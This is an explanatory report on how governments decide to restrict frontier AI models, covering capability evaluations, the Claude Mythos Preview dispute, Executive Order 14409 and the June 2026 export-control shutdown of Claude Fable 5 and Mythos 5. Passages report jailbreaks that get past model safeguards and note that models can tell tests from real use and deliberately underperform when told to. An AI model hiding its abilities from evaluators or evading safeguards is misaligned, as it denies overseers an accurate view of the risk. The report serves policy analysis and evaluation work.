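# How governments decide whether to restrict frontier AI models

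## What it means to restrict a model, and what officials can know

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the leading versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. They write software, answer research questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of these abilities are also useful to attackers. A model that can find flaws in a company's code for engineers to fix can also find them for someone who wants to break in and steal data.

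For most of the history of frontier AI, developers in the United States decided for themselves when to release a model. In 2026 the US government began to delay, narrow and halt releases. A restriction, in the broad sense, is any government act that stops or delays access to a model or limits who may use it, whether by law, order or request.

### The forms a restriction can take

How much a restriction achieves depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets users send requests. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so nobody can recall it. The table lists forms of restriction from mildest to strictest.

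| Form | What happens | On an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Request for early access | Officials ask to test the model before release; the developer may refuse | Useful only before the developer publishes the weights |
| Staged release | The developer opens the model to a few chosen users first and to everyone later | Works until publication, then ends for good |
| Limit on who may use it | The developer shuts out some users, such as foreigners or unvetted firms | Fails, since nobody checks who runs a downloaded copy |
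| Licence requirement | The developer needs a government permit to release the model or to serve certain users | Can stop publication by a developer within the government's reach; cannot touch copies already out |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches off a model already in use | Removes the official copy and leaves the rest running |

In practice, these forms overlap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's model-testing unit, signed early-access agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios noted in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models. A developer that agrees under those conditions may welcome the help or may be trying to avoid an order, and an outsider can't tell which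 from the agreement. A licence requirement can also lead to a withdrawal. When the Commerce Department demanded licences in June 2026 before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two most advanced models, the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?*.

The last column of the table is bleak because almost every control depends on the model running on the developer's own computers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer hosting a model can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards, and retire the model. The developer loses these controls over any copy that someone else holds. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training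 from a large open-weight model for under $200 of computing. Barnett (2026), who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse in *The Closing Window*. Officials therefore have to decide whether to restrict an open-weight model before it is published, when they know least about it.

### How a capability evaluation works

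Most of what officials know comes from capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. Those that matter to governments mostly cover cyberattacks, biology and the ability to act without supervision. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, describes its methods in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The cheapest are question sets that a computer marks. In longer tasks, the model produces a piece of work, such as a laboratory protocol, which graders score. In agent tasks, the model gets tools and a simulated environment, such as a company network to break into. Experts also attack the model's safeguards directly, and in uplift studies researchers measure how much better people do with the model than without it.

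Developers test their own models first, and many have published frameworks listing the protections they will add when a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. These frameworks may bind developers only weakly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores cover written commitments, which may differ from practice. Still, most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" about steps as large as pausing development, so officials have little to rely on.

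Governments therefore test models too. CAISI, which is part of NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025. Private testers work alongside them, including the nonprofits METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can finish on its own, and FAR.AI, which attacks safeguards.

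A joint test of Kimi K3 shows the kind of evidence officials receive. The Chinese developer Moonshot launched the model on July 16, 2026 and said it would publish the weights by July 27. A week after the launch, the two government institutes released their findings on its cyber capabilities, which CAISI (2026) published as a preliminary assessment. On one benchmark, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, which the leading models achieved on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

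The testers then ran Kimi K3 in a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had access. CAISI also listed the test's limits: the network had no human defenders, the model faced no consequences for actions that would set off an alarm, and the designers had made sure that the attack could be completed. An official who read the report would have a fair idea of how Kimi K3 compared with its rivals, but much less idea of how many real break-ins would follow from publishing the model.

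### Why a score does not settle the matter

A test result applies to one version of a model, in one set-up, on one date, and a low score may only mean that the testers did not get the best out of the model. Models that fail with no tools and a plain instruction often succeed with a better set-up, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which the set-up made a much larger difference on some tasks than the choice of model version. Testers sometimes knowingly accept lower scores. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI caps how much text a model may process on each task so that it can compare models over the years, and acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. Even with the cap, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all of the longest tasks in the set, so the institute could not tell where its ability ended. A later version of the same model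 then finished a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. UK AISI found that some models can deliberately underperform when told to, though as of late 2025 it had not caught one doing so unprompted during testing. Tests can also overstate what a model can do. OECD.AI's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* points out that scores can be inflated or the test can be too unlike the world. A network without defenders is an obvious example of an unrealistic test.

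Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to keep a model from giving dangerous help. Government testers often work with these switched off to learn the most a model could do, but the public gets the model with them on. The risk from the public version therefore depends on how hard it is to jailbreak, that is, to get help the safeguards should block. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work for a whole class of tasks rather than just one, in every system it had tested, but the effort needed varied widely. For two models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes with the first and more than seven hours with the second. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) found that the cost of breaking four leading models differed more than a hundredfold. Two models with the same raw ability can therefore carry very different risks, and the developer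 of a closed model can respond to a bad test result by strengthening the safeguards, which lowers the risk without changing the model's ability.

Officials would most like to know a model's marginal uplift, which is how much it adds to a user's power to do harm beyond what existing tools already give. Plenty of dangerous information is already online, and a model that only repeats it adds little. Researchers measure uplift by comparing a group given the internet with a group given the internet plus AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on eight sets of tasks relevant to biological weapons. Those tasks were done on a computer, and testing whether such help carries over to laboratory work is slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026)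 describes an in-person trial with 153 people that ran for eight weeks. A trial that long would not have fit into the eleven days between the launch of Kimi K3 and the date Moonshot had set for releasing its weights.

Uplift also depends on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the harm attackers would do with little or no AI, then using expert judgment to help estimate what AI adds. Several developers instead compare their models with competitors' models, and Stelling and colleagues worry that this lets standards fall across the industry. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the danger can keep growing without any single release seeming to justify a restriction.

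### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in twenty new frontier models gives dangerous uplift, and that a test flags 90% of those models and 20% of the rest. A flagged model would then have about a 19% chance of being dangerous.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous. A test flags 45 of these and 190 of the other 950, so a flagged model has about a 19% chance of being dangerous (45 of 235). Doctors face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases. A negative result is more informative, because only five of the 765 models the test clears are dangerous, or about 0.7%.

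Neither figure says what to do. Delay has a cost, C, which society pays whether or not the model is dangerous: research not done, products not sold, software flaws that defenders did not find in time. Let H be the harm that the delay would avoid if the model is dangerous, and p the chance that it is. Restricting makes sense when

p × H > C

If a model has a 19% chance of being dangerous, delaying it is worthwhile only if H, the harm avoided if it is dangerous, is a little over five times C, the cost of the delay. If a delay costs $1 billion and would avoid $3 billion of harm from a dangerous model, the expected saving is about $0.6 billion, so the official should allow the release. If it would avoid $20 billion, the expected saving is $3.8 billion, so the official should delay the release, even though the test result is the same and the model is still probably harmless. A cleared model would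 be worth delaying only if H were some 150 times C, which is conceivable for a pandemic.

H covers only the harm that the delay prevents. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier. If that gap holds, restricting a closed model gives defenders some months to prepare, and the benefit of those months has to justify the restriction.

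The weakest number in the example is the starting estimate that one in twenty models is dangerous. It is a judgment, because nobody has a thousand frontier models to count. If the estimate were one in five, the same alarm would mean a 53% chance of danger. Two careful officials can therefore read the same test report and disagree only because they started with different estimates.

More testing helps, but the gain is limited because similar tests tend to make the same errors. If a second test's errors were independent of the first's, a second positive would raise 19% to about 52%. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how many tests a model should have to pass before one can be 99% sure it is fit for release. It assumes that each test misses 30% of unfit models and wrongly fails 5% of fit ones, and that unfit candidates outnumber fit ones a hundred to one. The model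 would have to pass eight tests if their errors were independent, 74 if the errors were moderately correlated, and 5,182 if the correlation were stronger. In the last case, the tests would also reject more than nine in ten fit models. These figures are calculated from assumed values, not measured from real release tests, but they suggest that a second agency running much the same test adds little.

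### What else can move an official

Mehta (2026) observes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that discovering a risk is not the same as acting on it, and draws a comparison with bank regulation before the 2008 crisis. Because tests leave so much open, other factors can decide whether a government restricts a model. Each factor should leave evidence, but the quality varies. The text of an order can be read directly, a meeting is often known only from unnamed officials, and a motive nearly always has to be inferred.

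The most straightforward explanation for a restriction is a visible jump in capability. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two models then exceeded that trend. If a jump like this drove a restriction, officials would act soon after the result, name the ability that worried them, and treat another company's model with similar scores the same way. If they treated the two models differently, that would suggest another reason for the restriction.

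A government's decision might reflect companies' access and lobbying, which Barnett counts among the things that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Signs of this would be a draft that changes after a meeting with a company, or conditions that one developer can meet and its rivals can't. Meetings alone prove little, because officials have to talk to developers to learn what the models do. Companies may also lobby for restrictions as well as against them.

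Rivalry with other countries can be a reason for or against restricting a model. A government that fears falling behind China has reason to allow a quick release at home, but it may also want to shut foreigners out to keep an advantage. NIST lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of the CAISI agreements, though this has no direct bearing on whether a model is safe. When officials decide on the basis of rivalry, the nationality of the user or developer will probably matter more than the model's test score.

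The influence of public opinion is the hardest to identify. One sign would be a decision that a politician, rather than an agency, announces after a widely reported incident or shortly before an election. But an incident that frightens voters also frightens officials, so timing alone can't show whether officials acted because of public pressure or their own fear. Public opinion may also discourage restriction as more people come to depend on these models.

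Officials restrict models using the legal powers they have. An export control requires a government licence before anyone gives foreigners a listed technology, but it does not stop a criminal at home from using it. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes a set amount of computing, and a regulator can know how much computing was used before anyone tests the model. When a restriction fits the statute better than the danger, the statute probably shaped it. An official with no statute to use can still ask a developer to restrict a model, and the request's influence depends on what the developer thinks would happen if it refused.

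## Claude Mythos Preview and the executive order of June 2026

President Trump removed federal controls on AI on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, by cancelling the Biden administration's 2023 order on safe AI (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would benefit it (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026).

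Relations got worse in early 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Defense Department to bar the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons, and the department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and designated the company a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American business.

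On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at cyberattacks to release to the public. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. No official had ordered Anthropic to restrict the model, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to Fortune (2026). On April 17, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at the White House, which wanted wider access to Mythos Preview (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access*, 2026). Federal agencies had started testing the model despite the quarrel with the Pentagon. Axios reported that the administration's hands-off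 approach was "breaking down" as models grew more powerful (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

### How large the jump was

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not. Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both skills. Its best evidence was for writing exploits, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives that skill as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

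*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests of the model. One test used flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In another test, each model got one try at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and the researchers graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached no higher than the third step, and only once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched programs.

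The researchers also had Mythos Preview search for unknown flaws. They gave it a program's source code in an environment cut off from the internet, with a paragraph of instructions that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. The runs uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, and produced several dozen other findings.

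Outsiders could check little of this at first. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. It published digital fingerprints of some findings so it could later prove that it had them in April. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. This is reassuring about those reports, but Anthropic had hired the reviewers.

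UK AISI, which had no stake in selling the model, tested it before release. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges that required breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model had solved any challenge at that level before April 2025. The institute also had the model attempt the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that testers later used to evaluate Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

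The increase from 16 steps to 22 is much smaller than the increase from two exploits to 181, but both can be true of the same model. An exploit either works or fails, so a moderate gain in skill can take a model from almost never succeeding to succeeding often. UK AISI called Mythos Preview "a step up" in a field where models were already improving fast. As with the later test of Kimi K3, the result could not show whether the model could break into a well-defended network.

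Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the broadest review of the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval three to thirteen months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out soon afterwards, was about three months ahead (one to five months). The index overlaps with the other testers' work, because UK AISI and Anthropic each built some of the tests on which Mythos Preview gained most.

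Epoch AI was less convinced than Anthropic that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws on record among 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of free usage into Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The best counter-evidence comes from curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI concluded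 that the improvement in finding flaws mostly consisted of fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

Part of the public argument arose because people had tested different versions of Mythos Preview. Some early comparisons used a version that had about the same cyber ability as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a stronger one. In UK AISI's second round of tests, the stronger version completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts. UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten, the same as Mythos Preview in the first round.

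When drafting the order, officials had only Anthropic's claims, UK AISI's results and whatever their own agencies had found, which the government has not published. Epoch AI's review came out on June 11, nine days after Trump signed. The evidence officials had justified concern about exploits but did not clearly set Anthropic's model apart from OpenAI's. Yet the government watched the growing list of organisations with access to Mythos Preview more closely than the one for GPT-5.5, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Possible explanations are that Mythos Preview was better at writing exploits, that it came first, or that the administration had bad relations with Anthropic.

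### Who was allowed to use it

The launch announcement from Anthropic (2026) names twelve organisations, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 more American software companies followed, chosen in consultation with US security agencies. A small group in a private online forum got into the model without permission on the day of the announcement, according to a source and documents cited by Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

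In late April Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 organisations to the model's users, and the White House objected, as an unnamed official confirmed to Lowenkron and Anderson. Officials reportedly feared that more users would leave less computing power for the government, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "Compute is not a constraint". Kahn, also relying on press reports, gives national security as the reason. The objection was a government restriction in the broad sense, and it seems to have worked for several weeks without a published order.

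Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The two sides' accounts differ most over these 50, and the government's side comes largely from unnamed White House officials who spoke to the Washington Post. In their account, summarised in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026), Anthropic did not identify the new organisations for several days, so the administration began to consider export controls. Officials then discovered a South Korean telecom company that they suspected of links to China, and came to doubt that Anthropic could protect sensitive technology.

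Anthropic has said little in its own name about the dispute. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced on June 2 that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, after "several weeks of close collaboration" with partners that included the US government. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic cut off the telecom company quickly once the government asked. The officials have reason to describe Anthropic as careless, and this source has just as much reason to describe it as cooperative.

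If all 111 organisations were new, adding the other 50 gives 161, close to the roughly 150 that Anthropic announced. The government would then have approved about two-thirds of the expansion, and the officials' complaint would be specifically about a late addition to a list they had already cleared. This doesn't establish whether Anthropic broke an agreement or merely surprised people who expected to be asked. No licence requirement covered the model at the time, and neither side has published the terms on which Anthropic submitted the list.

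WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* identified the telecom company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. SK Telecom earned only about $1.9 million from China in 2024 and had seven employees there. It kept a stake worth roughly $17 million in an old joint venture with China Unicom, a state-owned carrier. SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, does extensive business in China. SK Telecom had invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to include it. SK Telecom responded that there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China", Asia Business Daily reported in *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*.

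That denial is hard to reconcile with the joint venture, but a small investment is weak evidence that a company would pass a model to Beijing. Any concern about the parent's business would apply equally to SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group that received access in the same expansion, as Tom's Hardware notes in *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The officials may have had intelligence that they could not share. On the public record, the case against SK Telecom rests on its nationality and business ties, with no reported misuse of the model.

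The government did not threaten export controls when it asked Anthropic to remove the carrier, according to WIRED's sources. It imposed export controls on two newer models on June 12, after a separate complaint about safeguards.

### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

The administration was working on a general policy while it argued with Anthropic over the list. Some officials wanted far more than a voluntary scheme. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, head of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

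The draft that the White House showed companies on May 19 was voluntary. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it asked developers to submit certain frontier models for government review at least 90 days before release and to give critical infrastructure operators early access. Kahn instead describes the review as lasting up to 90 days. If SiliconANGLE is right, 90 days was a minimum, which would have been a much heavier request.

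Trump was due to sign on May 21, but he called the ceremony off when some of the invited executives were already travelling to Washington. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. Sacks had called him that day, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop competing models, made similar calls. Semafor, citing unnamed people, reported that opponents also worked through sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

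Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings on the order, where he reportedly said he would not oppose it. According to a Politico account that Kahn relays, he later told Trump that voluntary testing would become de facto licensing, in which developers don't release models without approval even though no law requires it. He also feared that a later administration could easily make the scheme mandatory. The first worry was reasonable, since a company that depends on government contracts may not feel free to refuse testing.

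Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that stronger models were coming and that it could not delay forever. On June 1 Trump met his advisers, with Sacks on the phone, and approved a version with a 30-day window. He signed it the next day as Executive Order 14409.

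### What section 3 of the order provides

Most of the order concerns defence. Agencies must strengthen their networks, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and government can coordinate finding software flaws and releasing patches. Section 3 deals with frontier models. The order is published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

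The process starts with a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, which the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to develop within 60 days. The order itself sets no threshold. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats two companies alike. However, publishing the test would tell adversaries what the government knows and make the test easier to game.

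The threshold covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. This narrow scope is good evidence that Mythos Preview shaped the order. Choosing the NSA also settled part of a dispute among agencies. The Commerce Department had wanted to keep leading model testing through CAISI, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job, and section 3 gives Commerce only a consultative role.

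The order tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a company can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This period ends at the first release to any outside partner, although WIRED described it as ending at public release. A developer that gave officials the full 30 days and then spent two months with selected companies would therefore reach the public after about 90 days, while one that went straight to public release would need to wait at most 30.

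Thirty days is long enough to run many existing tests, but not an uplift study like the eight-week biology trial. The order does not specify how close to final a model must be when the government gets it. This matters because UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview improved markedly from one version to the next.

The developer and the government can then choose the trusted partners together to protect critical infrastructure. Officials and Anthropic had already been doing this informally with the Glasswing list. Section 3 put the practice in writing but set no rule for settling disagreements. The order still lets a developer admit a company the government distrusts, though this may harm the developer's relations with officials.

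The last clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers Congress has given them elsewhere, so an agency with authority over exports could still require a licence, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

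The Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the NSA sets the threshold narrowly. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the scheme would probably change little in practice because the major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. This seems right about the testing itself, but the order did more to change who in government would see the models, and it gave officials a say in who the first outside users would be.

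### How much the industry shaped the order

The postponement is the clearest sign of industry influence. Companies saw the draft on a Tuesday, three prominent technology figures lobbied against it, and by Thursday the president had postponed an order that agencies had spent weeks negotiating. The version he later signed had a window a third as long. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling this the AI industry's "latest victory".

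CSIS goes further and argues that technology executives have an "astonishing sway" over the executive branch. That claim calls for some caution, because CSIS compared the signed order with a leaked draft and found only one notable difference, the shorter window. The change gave opponents a lighter scheme but did not end it, and both versions let a company refuse.

The industry was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the May draft, while Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against it. Anthropic and OpenAI had the models most likely to be covered and were already sharing them with the government, so a formal scheme would have added little to what they were already doing and might have made their rivals do the same. Musk and Zuckerberg may have expected it to delay their own products eventually. These motives are inferred from commercial interests, and both men may simply have believed what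 they told the president about China.

It is less clear who was responsible for each clause. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the language against licensing. The source also credited Sacks with securing the 30-day window and keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. But the May draft was already voluntary, so Sacks may have won that point earlier or held off a late attempt to reverse it, or the source may have given him too much credit. People who describe private negotiations to reporters often favor one side, and the White House has not published the drafts or a record of the meetings.

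Comparing drafts also misses any influence that came before the first draft. The choice of a voluntary scheme over Hassett's licensing idea may have been the largest concession to industry, but no known draft shows the administration moving from one to the other. Developers may have talked officials out of licensing, or officials who had spent a year opposing regulation may have needed no persuading. Axios reports that Trump himself was not keen on the earlier order. Lobbying works best on people who already lean toward the lobbyist's position, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

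The best evidence of why Trump approved the order comes from people familiar with the discussions, who told WIRED that he felt there was enough "industry buy-in" for 30 days. If they are right, the danger from models like Mythos Preview persuaded his aides that they needed an order, but the government could ask only for what the companies would accept. Voters seem to have mattered less. In the week of the cancelled May signing, more than 60 of Trump's allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. A poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found 87% in favour of letting the government block models that threaten national security, a power the order did not grant.

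## The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic released its next model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for the vetted organisations in Project Glasswing. On June 12 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either version, and that night Anthropic switched both off worldwide. They came back on July 1. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the licence requirement was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

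Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. When a classifier blocked a question about cyberattacks or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Mythos 5 had fewer of these restrictions because its users were supposed to be defenders.

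Government testers examined Fable 5 before its launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic told the government about the June 9 launch date several times and that nobody objected. Anthropic later claimed that the government had given explicit approval.

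Officials complained afterwards that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the new executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. It is hard to see which part they meant, because the order's review scheme was voluntary and the agencies had until August to develop the test for which models it covered. Anthropic could have offered the government more time to examine the model, but there was not yet a procedure for the company to violate.

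### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon got past one of Fable 5's safeguards and had the model point out flaws in software, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding with White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. He also stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every frontier model.

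That account comes from two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a Politico source familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Both versions could be true, but in the first, officials came across the problem by chance, while in the second they were already looking for one.

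At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them. Some may have been Anthropic's competitors. The public record doesn't show whether these companies had found problems themselves or were passing on what they had heard about Amazon's findings. Independent findings would be much stronger evidence than repeated reports of Amazon's.

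Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The deadline passed at 2:30, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that Trump agreed with the concerns about the model.

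The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. David Sacks, who was still advising the administration, wrote on X that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei in one call that he was making a bad decision. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

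Both accounts may be sincere. Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow, and he may have been willing to work on a repair. But Anthropic did not announce a repair until June 30, so all it could have done in 90 minutes was switch the model off. An official who had asked for a fix or a withdrawal that afternoon would have taken an offer to keep talking as a refusal.

### How a licence requirement became a worldwide shutdown

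Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs export controls, require a single company to get a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish a rule or invite comments first. Commerce has mostly used such letters to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains.

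The letter to Anthropic was far broader, requiring the company to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

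The phrase "wherever located" extended the order to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States legally exports it to that person's home country. For example, showing a controlled design to a Canadian engineer in Seattle counts as exporting it to Canada. The rule exempts U.S. citizens and permanent residents.

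A manufacturer can obey this rule by checking the passports of the few people who work on a design. But Anthropic had, by its own account, made Fable 5 available to hundreds of millions of people, and it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. Many of them used the model through other companies' products, which forwarded their requests automatically. Even Anthropic's foreign employees could no longer use the models, including any who might have helped repair the safeguard.

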